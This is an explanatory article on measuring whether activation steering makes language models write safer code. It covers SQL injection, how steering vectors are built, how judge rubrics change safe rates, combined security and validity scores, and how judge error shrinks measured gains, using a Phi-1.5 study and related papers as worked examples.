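# Measuring whether steering makes generated code safer: LLM judges, human checks and confidence intervals

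## Steering, safe rates and a worked example

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights and prompt stay the same. Since 2025, several research groups have applied it to computer security. Language models write a great deal of software, some of it with security vulnerabilities, and shifting a model's activations in the right direction may lead it to write safer code.

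To test whether steering makes generated code safer, a researcher has the model complete a set of programming prompts with and without steering, then labels each completion safe or vulnerable. The safe rate is the share of completions labelled safe. Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge.

Dubovikov (2025), in *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5*, took this approach with a small Microsoft model of 1.3 billion parameters. The study was a side project posted on the forum LessWrong. Dubovikov reported a safe rate of 0.33 without steering and 0.83 with it, on 18 prompts. The study is short enough to follow in full and has most of the difficulties that larger studies face.

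### SQL injection

Programs that keep their data in a database usually fetch it with queries written in SQL, a query language. Often the query has to include something that a user typed, such as an email address. The careless way to do this is to paste the user's text into the query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

With an ordinary address this works. But suppose a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the email box. The first quote mark closes the string early, and the database receives this:

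```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The condition is now true for every row, so the visitor gets everybody's orders. This is SQL injection: text that should have been data has become part of the command. The usual protection is a parameterised query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the user's text separately from the command, so it treats a quote mark in that text as an ordinary character.

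The two versions differ by a few characters at one spot, where a model writing from left to right more or less commits to one version by producing either a quote mark or a placeholder. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* that code vulnerabilities are often localised in this way. In their example of SQL injection under steering, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the start of a Python web function that records a stock order. The model pasted the username and the order into the query when steered towards insecure code, and wrote placeholders when steered towards secure code.

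### How a steering vector works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

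Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. They recorded the activations for both at the same layer and subtracted one from the other. A single pair gives a noisy result, because two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. For safe and unsafe code the recipe is

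$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_\ell(x_i^{\text{safe}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{unsafe}})\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of prompt pairs and $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives the version that takes this activation at the last token of each prompt, the position Dubovikov also used. What the two halves of a pair share, such as the programming language, should mostly cancel in the subtraction. What remains is whatever differs consistently between the safe and the unsafe side. That may be the idea of safe code, or something that merely comes along with it.

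To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the model's activations at the same layer while it generates:

$$a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes it towards unsafe code. In a toy model with two numbers per token, if activations average (3, 1) on the safe prompts and (1, 2) on the unsafe ones, the steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). At strength 1, adding this vector changes an activation of (0, 4) to (2, 3).

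The researcher has to choose the layer and the strength, usually by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that the effects were largest around layer 13 and that high strengths spoiled the text. High strengths also spoil code. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) steered five models away from misuse of cryptographic functions, measuring strength in units based on the natural spread of each model's activations. When they doubled the strength from one unit to two, the share of outputs that were both secure and structurally valid fell in four of the five models.

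### From completions to a safe rate

An LLM judge receives a text prompt containing the instructions (the rubric), the code to label and often the task that the code was meant to perform, and it replies in text. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used a typical prompt of this kind to test whether models can spot vulnerable code. The prompt described one type of weakness, gave two vulnerable and two safe examples, presented the new code, and asked for a plain yes or no.

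Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether code does its job. GPT-4.1 listed the inconsistencies between the task and the code and graded the severity of each. Yan and Yao then converted these grades into a final label, counting the code as correct only if there were no inconsistencies or all of them were negligible. To find vulnerabilities, they used CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

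Whoever does the labelling, the arithmetic is the same. Write $y_i = 1$ if completion $i$ has the label safe and $y_i = 0$ if it has the label vulnerable. For $n$ completions, the safe rate is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

and the vulnerability rate is $1 - S$. The researcher computes $S$ separately for each arm of the experiment: the baseline arm, without steering, and one steered arm for every combination of layer and strength. Some studies take several completions per prompt. Lu and colleagues took 30 from each of 200 prompts, which gave 6,000 outputs per model and condition, and worked out the rate for each prompt before averaging.

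A high safe rate does not mean that the code is useful. Wendlinger and colleagues tried putting a comment about security before the prompt as an alternative to steering. StarCoder2's security rate reached 82%, but only 20% of its outputs passed the functional tests. They found that models given this comment often wrote only comments. For this reason, several recent studies also report a second rate, which counts only secure outputs that are also valid or working code. In Lu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share of secure outputs by 15 percentage points, and the share of outputs both secure and valid by just under 10 points.

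### The Phi-1.5 study

To make the steering vector, Dubovikov first wrote a few prompts by hand, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produce more in the same style, and used Phi-1.5 to complete them. An LLM judge labelled the completions, and he discarded the examples whose code was not safe or vulnerable as intended. That left 22 pairs, or 44 prompts. One safe prompt is four parameterised queries followed by an unfinished fifth. One vulnerable prompt consists of a function marked as insecure and a request for another like it.

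He then used the first eight pairs to find which layers had the most effect. He ran a vulnerable prompt through the model, but at one layer replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with the one from the matching safe prompt. He measured how far this moved the model's next-token predictions away from tokens such as the quote mark, the plus sign and `format`, and towards tokens such as `?` and `%s`. The last layers had by far the largest effect, so he extracted one vector for each of layers 20 to 23, calculated as the mean difference between safe and unsafe activations.

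He settled on a strength of about 1.0 by trial and error. At that strength, the model used a placeholder in a C# function's query, where it had previously pasted in a department name. At 2.0, the same prompt produced a query that ended in a long run of repeated placeholders. His text describes multiplying the layer's output by the scaled vector, but the method he says he follows adds the vector instead.

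For the evaluation he wrote 18 new prompts, each the beginning of a function, in Python, C++, C#, JavaScript and PHP. Most were neutral, but some hinted at vulnerable code, including one with a comment about executing a query directly for debugging. The post also shows a Java sample that it describes as neutral, but this arguably hints at safe code, since it already calls `prepareStatement`, Java's function for parameterised queries.

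Phi-1.5 completed the prompts without steering and with steering at layers 21, 22 and 23. Dubovikov had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every completion, using the same instructions he had used to select the 44 extraction prompts. He told it to assess SQL injection as if the rest of the syntax were correct. The safe rate was 0.33 at baseline and 0.83 with steering at layer 23. The chart shows 95% bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the results many times and recomputing the rate each time. He also checked the layer 23 outputs by hand, but doesn't mention doing the same for the evaluation's baseline outputs.

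The post gives only rates, but the counts can be inferred. With one completion for each of the 18 prompts, the rate can only move in steps of 1/18, or about 0.056. Six safe completions give 0.333 and fifteen give 0.833, so the headline result is most likely a rise from 6 to 15 safe completions, a net gain of nine prompts.

A gain of 50 percentage points is large beside most results in this field, though not without parallel:

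| Study and model | Evaluation prompts | Labeller | Safe rate, baseline | Safe rate, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubovikov, Phi-1.5 | 18 | LLM judge | 33% | 83% |
| Wendlinger and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 91, in ten runs | Two static analysers | 64% | 71% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 200, with 30 outputs each | Evaluator with a policy for each type of misuse | 62% | 77% |
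| Yan and Yao, Llama-3.1-8B, path traversal | 70 | CodeQL | 67% | 70% |
| Yan and Yao, Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe deserialisation | 51 | CodeQL | 35% | 100% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies cover different weaknesses, and Wendlinger and colleagues drop duplicates and code that does not compile before they count. The two rows from Yan and Yao show how much the gain can vary between weaknesses with the same model and method. They chose their settings on the same questions they report results on, and say that such figures show what the method can do rather than what a user should expect.

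Dubovikov acknowledges several limits of his work, which he did under time pressure. He did a manual check because he considers LLM judge measurements potentially noisy, and he suggests that a set of verified safe and unsafe completions would be better. He considers 44 extraction prompts few and would like them to cover more programming languages and more kinds of SQL injection. The model is small and has only basic coding ability. To check for side effects, he tried a factorial function and a greeting function. He found that steering harmed neither, and he recommends a proper comparison on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

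### What the rise from 0.33 to 0.83 leaves open

We must answer four questions before we can conclude from these two figures that steering makes Phi-1.5 write safer code. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one does not help answer the others.

Dubovikov's judge labels a completion safe if it has no SQL injection, even if the code is broken. For example, the query in the steered C# function has a placeholder for the department, but the printed completion breaks off before any line supplies the department's name. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether such a completion counts as safe.

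The judge may misapply its instructions even when the rubric is clear, and with 18 completions, two wrong labels in the same direction shift the rate by 0.11. Dubovikov also used the same judge to select the extraction prompts and to score the result, so any systematic error it makes would affect both steps.

The results from these 18 prompts may not generalize to others. Each prompt accounts for more than five percentage points of the safe rate. One person chose the prompts, the languages and the number of hints at vulnerable code, and a different mix could have changed both the baseline and the gain. The bootstrap error bars capture only part of this uncertainty, because they come from resampling the same 18 results.

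Any disturbance of a small model might change its code, so researchers compare the steering vector with random ones to test whether the gain depends on the vector's particular direction. Yan and Yao found that a random direction did not reduce the vulnerability rate. Another check is to reverse the vector. When Lu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of secure outputs fell from 62% to 33%. Dubovikov reports one reversed example, in which a parameterised query became one with values pasted into its text. This is encouraging, but he gives no safe rate for the reversed vector on the 18 prompts and no random control.

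A vector that passes these checks may still encode something other than security. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which the letter C, for instance, stood for "expected" behaviour. They kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Under all five reassignments, the vectors pushed the model more towards the old letter than towards the old meaning, mainly in the later layers. On another dataset, of moral judgements, the vectors pushed more towards the meaning.

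Those experiments did not involve code, but the same suspicion applies to the Phi-1.5 study. Dubovikov steered at late layers, which he had picked for their influence on tokens such as `?`, so his vector may partly encode "write a question mark here" rather than "keep the user's text out of the command". The runaway placeholders at strength 2.0 are consistent with this, as is the steered C# code, which contains a bare `?` where C# programs for Microsoft's SQL Server would normally have a named parameter such as `@dept`. Testing prompts where a question mark gives no protection could tell the two apart. For example, a placeholder cannot stand in for a table name, so when the user supplies that name, safe code must check it against a list of permitted names.

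## What the judge is told to count as a vulnerability

Dubovikov told his judge to look for SQL injection and not to reject code for syntax mistakes. The safe rate of 0.83 therefore means only that the judge found no SQL injection in about 15 of the 18 steered completions when it treated the rest of the code as correct. Under other instructions, the judge might have given the same completions a safe rate of 0.7 or 0.4 without making a mistake.

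The formula for the safe rate hides this, because the label $y_i$ looks like a property of the completion alone. It depends on the rubric as well. If $r$ stands for the rubric, a more complete formula is

$$S_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i(r)$$

Two studies with different rubrics measure different quantities, even if both call the result a safe rate. A judge may also misapply a clear rubric. A better judge would fix that, but even a perfect one would need a rubric to define what counts as a vulnerability.

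### Labelling the awkward outputs

For the Phi-1.5 prompts, a researcher might reasonably choose any of these four rubrics:

- Target flaw only: the code is safe if it has no SQL injection, whatever else is wrong with it. Dubovikov used this one.
- Any flaw: the code is safe if it has no security weakness of any kind.
- Must parse: the code is safe if it has no SQL injection and follows the grammar of its programming language.
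- Must do the task: the code is safe if it has no SQL injection and does what the function's name and comments ask for.

On a tidy program these rubrics usually agree. Phi-1.5 did not always write tidy programs.

In one example, the model had to write a C# function that returns a table of all employees in a given department. Steered at strength 1.0, it wrote a query with the condition `WHERE Department =?` and a limit of one row, began to build a table, and stopped in the middle of a statement. The department's name never enters the query, so there is no injection. The output also passes the any-flaw rubric, because the printed code does too little to be insecure. But the code does not parse. It also fails the task, because it never supplies a value for the placeholder or runs the query, and the query would return at most one employee.

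A limit on output length probably caused the break, because the unsteered version also stops abruptly, at the start of a second function. With more room, the model might have bound the department's name properly, or it might have replaced the question mark with the user's text, which would bring the injection back. Calling unfinished code safe is therefore partly a prediction about how it would have ended. A rubric that requires code to parse also needs a rule for trimming the output, such as cutting it after the first complete function. Otherwise, nearly every output that reaches the length limit will fail.

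At strength 2.0 the query starts in much the same way, then repeats `AND?` until the output ends. The string never closes, so the code cannot parse. But it contains no text from the user, so a judge that follows Dubovikov's instruction literally should label it safe. A researcher tuning strength on the safe rate alone would have no reason to stop at 1.0. Dubovikov stopped there because he read the outputs and saw that higher strengths broke the model's code.

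The debug prompt raises a different problem. It opens a Python function called `debug_raw_query`, which takes a `table_name` and a `user_input`, and it ends just as a query string begins. The post does not show what Phi-1.5 wrote next, but suppose it was this:

```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table_name} WHERE name = ?", (user_input,))
```

The user's input goes through a placeholder, but the table name goes straight into the query because a placeholder can't stand for a table name. This is ordinary, safe code if only the programmer's own code ever supplies the table name, but if the name comes from a web request, an attacker can use it to change the command. The prompt doesn't specify where the name comes from, so all four rubrics are ambiguous for this code, because the first question in each is whether there is SQL injection.

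The same ambiguity appears in published work. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) give an example where a model was asked to write a function that runs a backup script named by the caller. The generated code passes the script to the shell without checking it for malicious commands, which they present as a vulnerability that CodeQL missed. But the task was to run the caller's script, so whether the code is vulnerable depends on who is allowed to call the function, and the task description doesn't specify that.

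One remedy is to specify the attack. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 307 coding tasks in which every security test specifies an attack and an outcome that the attack must not achieve. The program passes if that outcome does not occur, whichever defence it uses. For the debug function, a test could supply the name of a table that the caller has no right to see and check whether its rows come back. The test's author still has to decide that the table name is open to attack, but the test records that decision. This method requires running the code, and much of what Phi-1.5 wrote probably would not run.

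The table shows the result of applying each rubric literally. The completions in its last two rows are invented. One is the debug function above, and the other is a login function that shows where the any-flaw rubric differs from the rest.

| Output | Target flaw only | Any flaw | Must parse | Must do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered C#, department name pasted into the query | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
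| Steered C#, strength 1.0 | Safe | Safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| Steered C#, strength 2.0 | Safe | Safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| Debug function (invented) | Depends on who sets the table name | Same | Same | Same |
| Login function with placeholders that compares passwords in plain text (invented) | Safe | Vulnerable | Safe | Safe |

The entries "not safe" and "vulnerable" differ because code that cannot run is useless, but nobody can attack it. If the judge has only two labels, under a strict rubric it must label broken code "vulnerable", so the vulnerability rate includes programs with no vulnerability.

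### How far the safe rate can move

The Phi-1.5 results are compatible with very different mixtures of working and broken code. Dubovikov mentions that some of the layer 23 outputs had syntax mistakes but does not say how many. Here is one constructed breakdown that matches his two safe rates:

| Type of completion (constructed counts) | Baseline arm | Steered arm |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, in code that parses | 12 | 3 |
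| No SQL injection, does the task, no other weakness | 4 | 5 |
| No SQL injection, does the task, has another weakness | 1 | 2 |
| No SQL injection, parses but does not do the task | 1 | 4 |
| No SQL injection, does not parse | 0 | 4 |

The table below shows the safe rate for these 36 completions under each rubric. The last row is a variant in which the researcher drops code that does not parse before calculating the rate.

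| Rubric (constructed data) | Baseline arm | Steered arm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target flaw only | 6/18 = 0.33 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Any flaw | 5/18 = 0.28 | 13/18 = 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Must parse | 6/18 = 0.33 | 11/18 = 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Must do the task | 5/18 = 0.28 | 7/18 = 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Target flaw only, unparseable code dropped | 6/18 = 0.33 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 0.45 |

The gain shrinks from nine prompts to two, although no completion has changed. If all nine of the extra safe completions worked, the gain would stay at 0.50 under every rubric. The published rates are consistent with both cases.

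### Should the judge ignore broken code?

Dubovikov's instruction is reasonable because he wanted to change only whether the model writes a quote mark or a placeholder. A missing bracket twenty tokens later is unrelated to that choice, so counting it as a security failure would only add noise.

Dubovikov also saw syntax mistakes in the baseline outputs, and the unsteered C# function calls `LoadFromSqlCommand`, a method that C#'s `DataTable` class does not have. If the rubric required working programs from a model this small, steered and unsteered outputs might both score close to zero. The experiment would then measure Phi-1.5's coding ability more than the effect of steering.

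Other researchers forgive some faults for similar reasons. When Dai and colleagues applied one security method to CodeLlama and Mistral, most of the generated code had faulty indentation, so they corrected it before running unit tests. Patir and colleagues use an LLM agent to install missing packages and fix the script that launches each program, but the agent does not correct faults in the program itself.

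But this argument assumes that the model produces broken code no more often with steering than without it. If steering breaks more code, a judge whose rubric ignores breakage will count some of that broken code as safe.

This has happened with other methods for making models write secure code. Dai and colleagues studied four methods, which retrain the model, rewrite its prompt or constrain its choice of tokens, and found that they often removed the vulnerable lines altogether or produced code unrelated to the task. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a function that passed its unit tests but let outside input choose a directory. With one of the methods applied, it wrote only the import lines and the function's header, which would pass any security test. None of the four methods adds a steering vector, but the runaway placeholders at strength 2.0 suggest that steering can fail in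 the same way.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained models with a reward for safe code. Because empty code would always count as safe, they penalised outputs much shorter than the model's original answer. They also tested ProSec, an earlier method without such a guard, which trains on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. ProSec raised CodeLlama's safe rate on one benchmark from 64% to 77%, but the average functionality score of the same outputs fell from 36% to 14%. Wu and colleagues then combined the two measures by setting the functionality score of every vulnerable output to zero and averaging again. ProSec lowered this combined score from 21% to under 10%, which means the model was producing less than half as much useful safe code as before, despite its higher safe rate.

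Dropping unparseable code does not solve the problem, because it removes broken completions from both the numerator and the denominator of the security rate. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports both a security rate calculated this way and the share of completions that are both secure and functional. SVEN, which guides the model with a learned prefix, raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's security rate from 69.4% to 80.9% but lowered the share of completions that were both secure and functional from 57.6% to 49.4%.

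Ignoring syntax is therefore defensible when measuring whether steering changed the security choice. But a rate computed this way cannot show that steering made the model's code better, and readers need another rate from the same outputs to distinguish the two effects.

### Secure, valid and both

Lu and colleagues report that second rate for CrypSteer, the method they used to steer five models away from misusing cryptographic functions. They record whether each output is secure, whether it is structurally valid, and whether it is both.

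To be valid, an output has to pass six checks. The code must parse or compile, its imports must exist, and it must use supported cryptographic functions. It must also include the operations that the task requires, pass the right kinds of argument, and connect the steps into a complete sequence. This standard is stricter than requiring the code to parse but weaker than requiring it to do the task, because nobody runs the code. Lu and colleagues looked into running it, but in an exploratory review of 500 outputs, only 76 suited reusable functional tests, because the programs didn't share a common way to start or receive data.

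For Llama-3.1-8B, the results over 6,000 outputs in each arm were as follows. The last two rows are derived from the first three.

| Share of outputs, Llama-3.1-8B | Baseline arm | Steered arm |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 62.08% | 77.08% |
| Valid | 72.67% | 69.50% |
| Secure and valid | 47.52% | 57.18% |
| Secure but not valid | 14.56% | 19.90% |
| Secure, among valid outputs only | 65.4% | 82.3% |

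About a third of the 15-point gain in security comes from code that fails the validity checks. But the share of secure outputs also rose by 17 points among valid outputs. That comparison is imperfect because steering affects which outputs are valid, so the valid outputs in the two arms come from slightly different sets of prompts. The share of all outputs that are both secure and valid avoids this problem because its denominator includes every output.

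The choice of rate can reverse the result. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on TypeScript tasks, the share of secure outputs rose from 56.9% to 62.5%, but the share that was both secure and valid fell from 40.3% to 38.4%. The fall is small and may be due to chance, but the share of outputs that were both secure and valid shows no sign of a gain.

Lu and colleagues also define "secure" differently from Dubovikov. They label a program "secure" when every relevant cryptographic call is secure, "misuse" when it has insecure calls and no secure ones, and "mixed" when it has both. They label everything else "unknown", including programs whose security depends on what the user enters. Only programs labelled "secure" count towards the rate. A program with no cryptography should therefore be labelled "unknown" and not count as secure, whereas a judge that looks only for SQL injection will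 pass a program with no SQL.

So a rubric can define safety as the absence of a flaw or as the presence of a defence. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, scores both, taking the fraction of expected defences that a piece of code contains and subtracting the fraction of known insecure patterns it contains. When Rashidi asked models to repair insecure code, they succeeded 77% of the time, but a recurring failure was to remove the insecure pattern without adding the correct defence. The steered C# query is in a similar state, since it has a placeholder but no value.

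The opposite mixture also occurs. With the vector reversed, Phi-1.5 pasted a user's name into a query and also passed the name separately, as if for a placeholder. Anyone looking only for signs of a defence could mistake this for safe code.

For the Phi-1.5 prompts, the judge could choose between four labels:

1. Injectable: text that an attacker controls can change the command.
2. Protected: the code binds or checks all such text before running the query.
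3. Unfinished: the code starts a query but breaks off before it supplies the values.
4. No query: the code never builds one, or is not recognisable as a program.

A reader could use these four counts for each arm to calculate the safe rate in whichever way suits the question. The steered C# function would count as unfinished. The output at strength 2.0 could count as either unfinished or no query, so the rubric would need to say how to classify endless repetition.

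The details of a rubric also affect what counts as a vulnerability. One of Lu and colleagues' categories concerns PBKDF2, which turns a password into a key by repeating a calculation many times. Their evaluator accepts 1,000 or more repetitions as secure, but the secure programs they used to build the steering vector use 100,000. Code that uses 5,000 repetitions therefore passes, but would fail if the threshold were 100,000.

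### Multiplying two separate scores

Yan and Yao also measure security and correctness, but combine them differently. Their method, DuoSteer, adds one steering vector for safety and another for correctness. They compute the vulnerability rate $V$ from CodeQL's labels and the correctness rate $C$ from GPT-4.1's.

The prompt for GPT-4.1 includes the instruction "Do NOT flag security-related issues as inconsistencies" and lists issues to ignore, including SQL injection. Without this instruction, GPT-4.1 might mark insecure code as incorrect, and a vulnerable output would lose points twice. The prompt classes a missing declaration of a software package as negligible, a logic error as major, and unfinished code as fatal. By these criteria, the steered C# function from Phi-1.5 would be incorrect.

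Judging correctness separately from security works less well when security is part of the task. One prompt in the Phi-1.5 study begins a function described as a safe database query "using query parameters". A correctness judge that ignores security could pass a version that pastes the user's name into the query, even though the description rules that out.

Yan and Yao summarise each result with the product $C(1-V)$, where $C$ is the correctness rate and $V$ is the vulnerability rate. This penalises methods that reduce vulnerabilities but break the code. On unsafe deserialisation, where a program loads untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code, adding a list of pitfalls to the prompt cut the vulnerability rate from 64.7% to 11.8%. It also cut correctness from 58.8% to 15.7%, so the product fell from 20.8 to 13.8.

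It is tempting to read the product as the share of outputs that are both safe and correct. That share is

$$P(\text{safe and correct}) = (1-V)\cdot P(\text{correct}\mid\text{safe})$$

where the last term is the correctness rate among safe outputs only. The product $C(1-V)$ puts the overall rate $C$ in its place. The two expressions are equal only if safe outputs are correct exactly as often as outputs in general, which is to say if safety and correctness are independent.

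Suppose that five of ten outputs are safe and five are correct. The product is 0.25. If the same five outputs are both, the true share is 0.5, and if the safe outputs are all broken, it is zero. In general the two rates only confine the share to a range:

$$\max(0,\; C-V)\;\le\; P(\text{safe and correct})\;\le\;\min(C,\; 1-V)$$

Applying this to Yan and Yao's results for Llama-3.1-8B shows how much depends on independence:

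| Weakness | Baseline: product | Baseline: possible share | Steered: product | Steered: possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 40–67% | 43.0 | 31–61% |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 35–45% | 79.1 | 78–82% |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 0–25% | 17.2 | 0–27% |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 | 35–41% | 56.0 | 53–61% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 20.8 | 0–35% | 94.1 | 94% |

These ranges leave out sampling error and describe only the outputs that Yan and Yao generated. For cross-site scripting, certificate validation and deserialisation, code that is both safe and correct became more common, however much the two properties overlap. For path traversal and code injection, the two rates are not enough to tell whether such code became more or less common. Yan and Yao have both labels for every output, so counting the outputs that are both safe and correct would show which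 happened.

Multiplying the secure rate by the valid rate can underestimate or overestimate the share of outputs that are both secure and valid. In Lu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, the product is 45.1% at baseline and 53.6% with steering, while the true shares are 47.5% and 57.2%. In Wu and colleagues' results for the original CodeLlama, the product is 23.4%, while the score calculated output by output is 21.0%.

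The definition of safety may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues count code as secure only if it contains a secure call, and broken code often has none. On the benchmark Wu and colleagues used, code counts as safe if a checker flags nothing, which favours broken code. Yan and Yao define safety in this second way, so their products may be somewhat too high.

They also checked correctness by running unit tests for the three weaknesses that had them, with 51 tasks each. With steering, the share of Llama's outputs that passed every test rose from 62.7% to 88.2% on deserialisation and from 43.1% to 51.0% on code injection. On cross-site scripting it fell from 86.3% to 78.4%, a drop of four tasks. GPT-4.1 had also judged four fewer outputs correct there, so the loss of function is not only due to errors by the judge. The loss is small compared with the fall in the vulnerability rate on the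 same tasks, from 54.9% to 3.9%.

The tests and the judge show the same direction of change for all three weaknesses, but their pass rates sometimes differ. On code injection at baseline, 43.1% of outputs passed the tests, but only 25.5% passed GPT-4.1's review. The judge's rubric may be stricter, since each task has only a few tests and GPT-4.1's catalogue counts an unhandled edge case as an error.

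Yan and Yao also tried a single vector for safety and correctness combined, and at strengths above 3 the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not code. They concluded that neither the safety rate nor the correctness rate was reliable for such output, and they did not count it as safe. Phi-1.5's repeated `AND?` is the same kind of output.

### Changing the judge's prompt

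Telling a judge which weakness to look for changes its labels. Wu and colleagues trained a model to detect vulnerabilities and compared versions with and without the name of the suspected weakness. Including the name raised the share of flagged code that was vulnerable from 54.0% to 59.4%, and the share of vulnerable code that was flagged from 78.8% to 81.2%. A rubric that covers only the target flaw is thus easier to apply, but it cannot show whether steering has replaced that flaw with another.

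*CIPHER* (2026), a study of insecure cryptographic code, describes how a judge's scores can drift with small changes to the prompt, the output format or randomness in the judge's replies. To limit this drift, *CIPHER* requires its judge to choose from a fixed list of vulnerabilities and identify the flawed lines, and combines several passes over each output. For SQL injection, the evidence would be the line where the user's text enters the query. Requiring the judge to identify this line would make it less likely to fail the steered C# function on general suspicion, though it could still pass the endless `AND?` output.

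Dubovikov's post describes his instruction about syntax but not the full prompt, so readers cannot tell what it included about table names or unfinished code. He used the same instructions to select the extraction prompts, so a prompt could stay on the safe side of a pair even if Phi-1.5 answered it with code that would never run.

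## How judges and static analysers err

A rubric defines what "safe" means, but a judge can still misapply it. A judge may label the same completion differently on different runs, which adds noise. It may also make mistakes at the same rates in both arms, which usually makes the effect of steering look smaller than it is. Mistakes are most dangerous when the judge makes more of one kind in the steered arm, because steering can then appear to help when it did nothing. Epidemiologists have studied this problem, called differential error, since the 1950s.

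### Labels that change between runs

Language models normally choose each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose an unlikely one. At temperature 0, an LLM judge should always give the same completion the same label, but small numerical differences on a provider's servers can still change the label.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10 of the 29 tasks, but on one reasoning task 56% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. Temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of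 the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

These figures probably overstate the noise in security labels. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. A judge that checks a single function for pasted text has a clearer task, and answer order can't affect the result.

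Even modest noise matters with 18 prompts. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong on each run, the safe rate for the same 18 completions will vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.07, equivalent to more than one prompt.

When a judge's label varies between runs, the usual remedy is to run it several times and take the majority label. Yagubyan found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But this only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge wrongly passes a vulnerable completion in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs will pass it 92% of the time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges that were consistent but each biased in its own direction, and concluded that repeated scoring makes a biased estimate more precise without correcting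 the bias.

### Constant error shrinks the gain

A judge's average error rates follow from its sensitivity, $Se$, the chance that it passes safe code, and its specificity, $Sp$, the chance that it fails vulnerable code. Code counts as safe or vulnerable according to a careful human's label under the same rubric. Many security papers treat "vulnerable" as the positive class, so what they call recall is specificity here.

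Let $p$ be the true safe rate. Safe completions make up a share $p$ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction $Se$ of them. Vulnerable completions make up the remaining $1-p$, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction $1-Sp$ of those. The expected observed safe rate $q$ is the sum:

$$q = p\cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the same formula and shows that the observed rate $q$ equals the true rate $p$ for every value of $p$ only if the judge is perfect. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe code, the formula becomes $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$. If no completion is safe, the observed rate is still 0.1, and if all are safe, it is only 0.9. The two rates are equal only when the true rate is 0.5.

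Now compare two arms, with true rates $p_0$ at baseline and $p_1$ under steering. If $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same in both, subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$q_1 - q_0 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The factor $Se+Sp-1$, the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the code. Values between 0 and 1 shrink the measured gain, which is called attenuation. As *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out, constant error rates rescale every treatment effect by the same factor. Apart from noise, they would therefore not change the order of Dubovikov's three steered layers.

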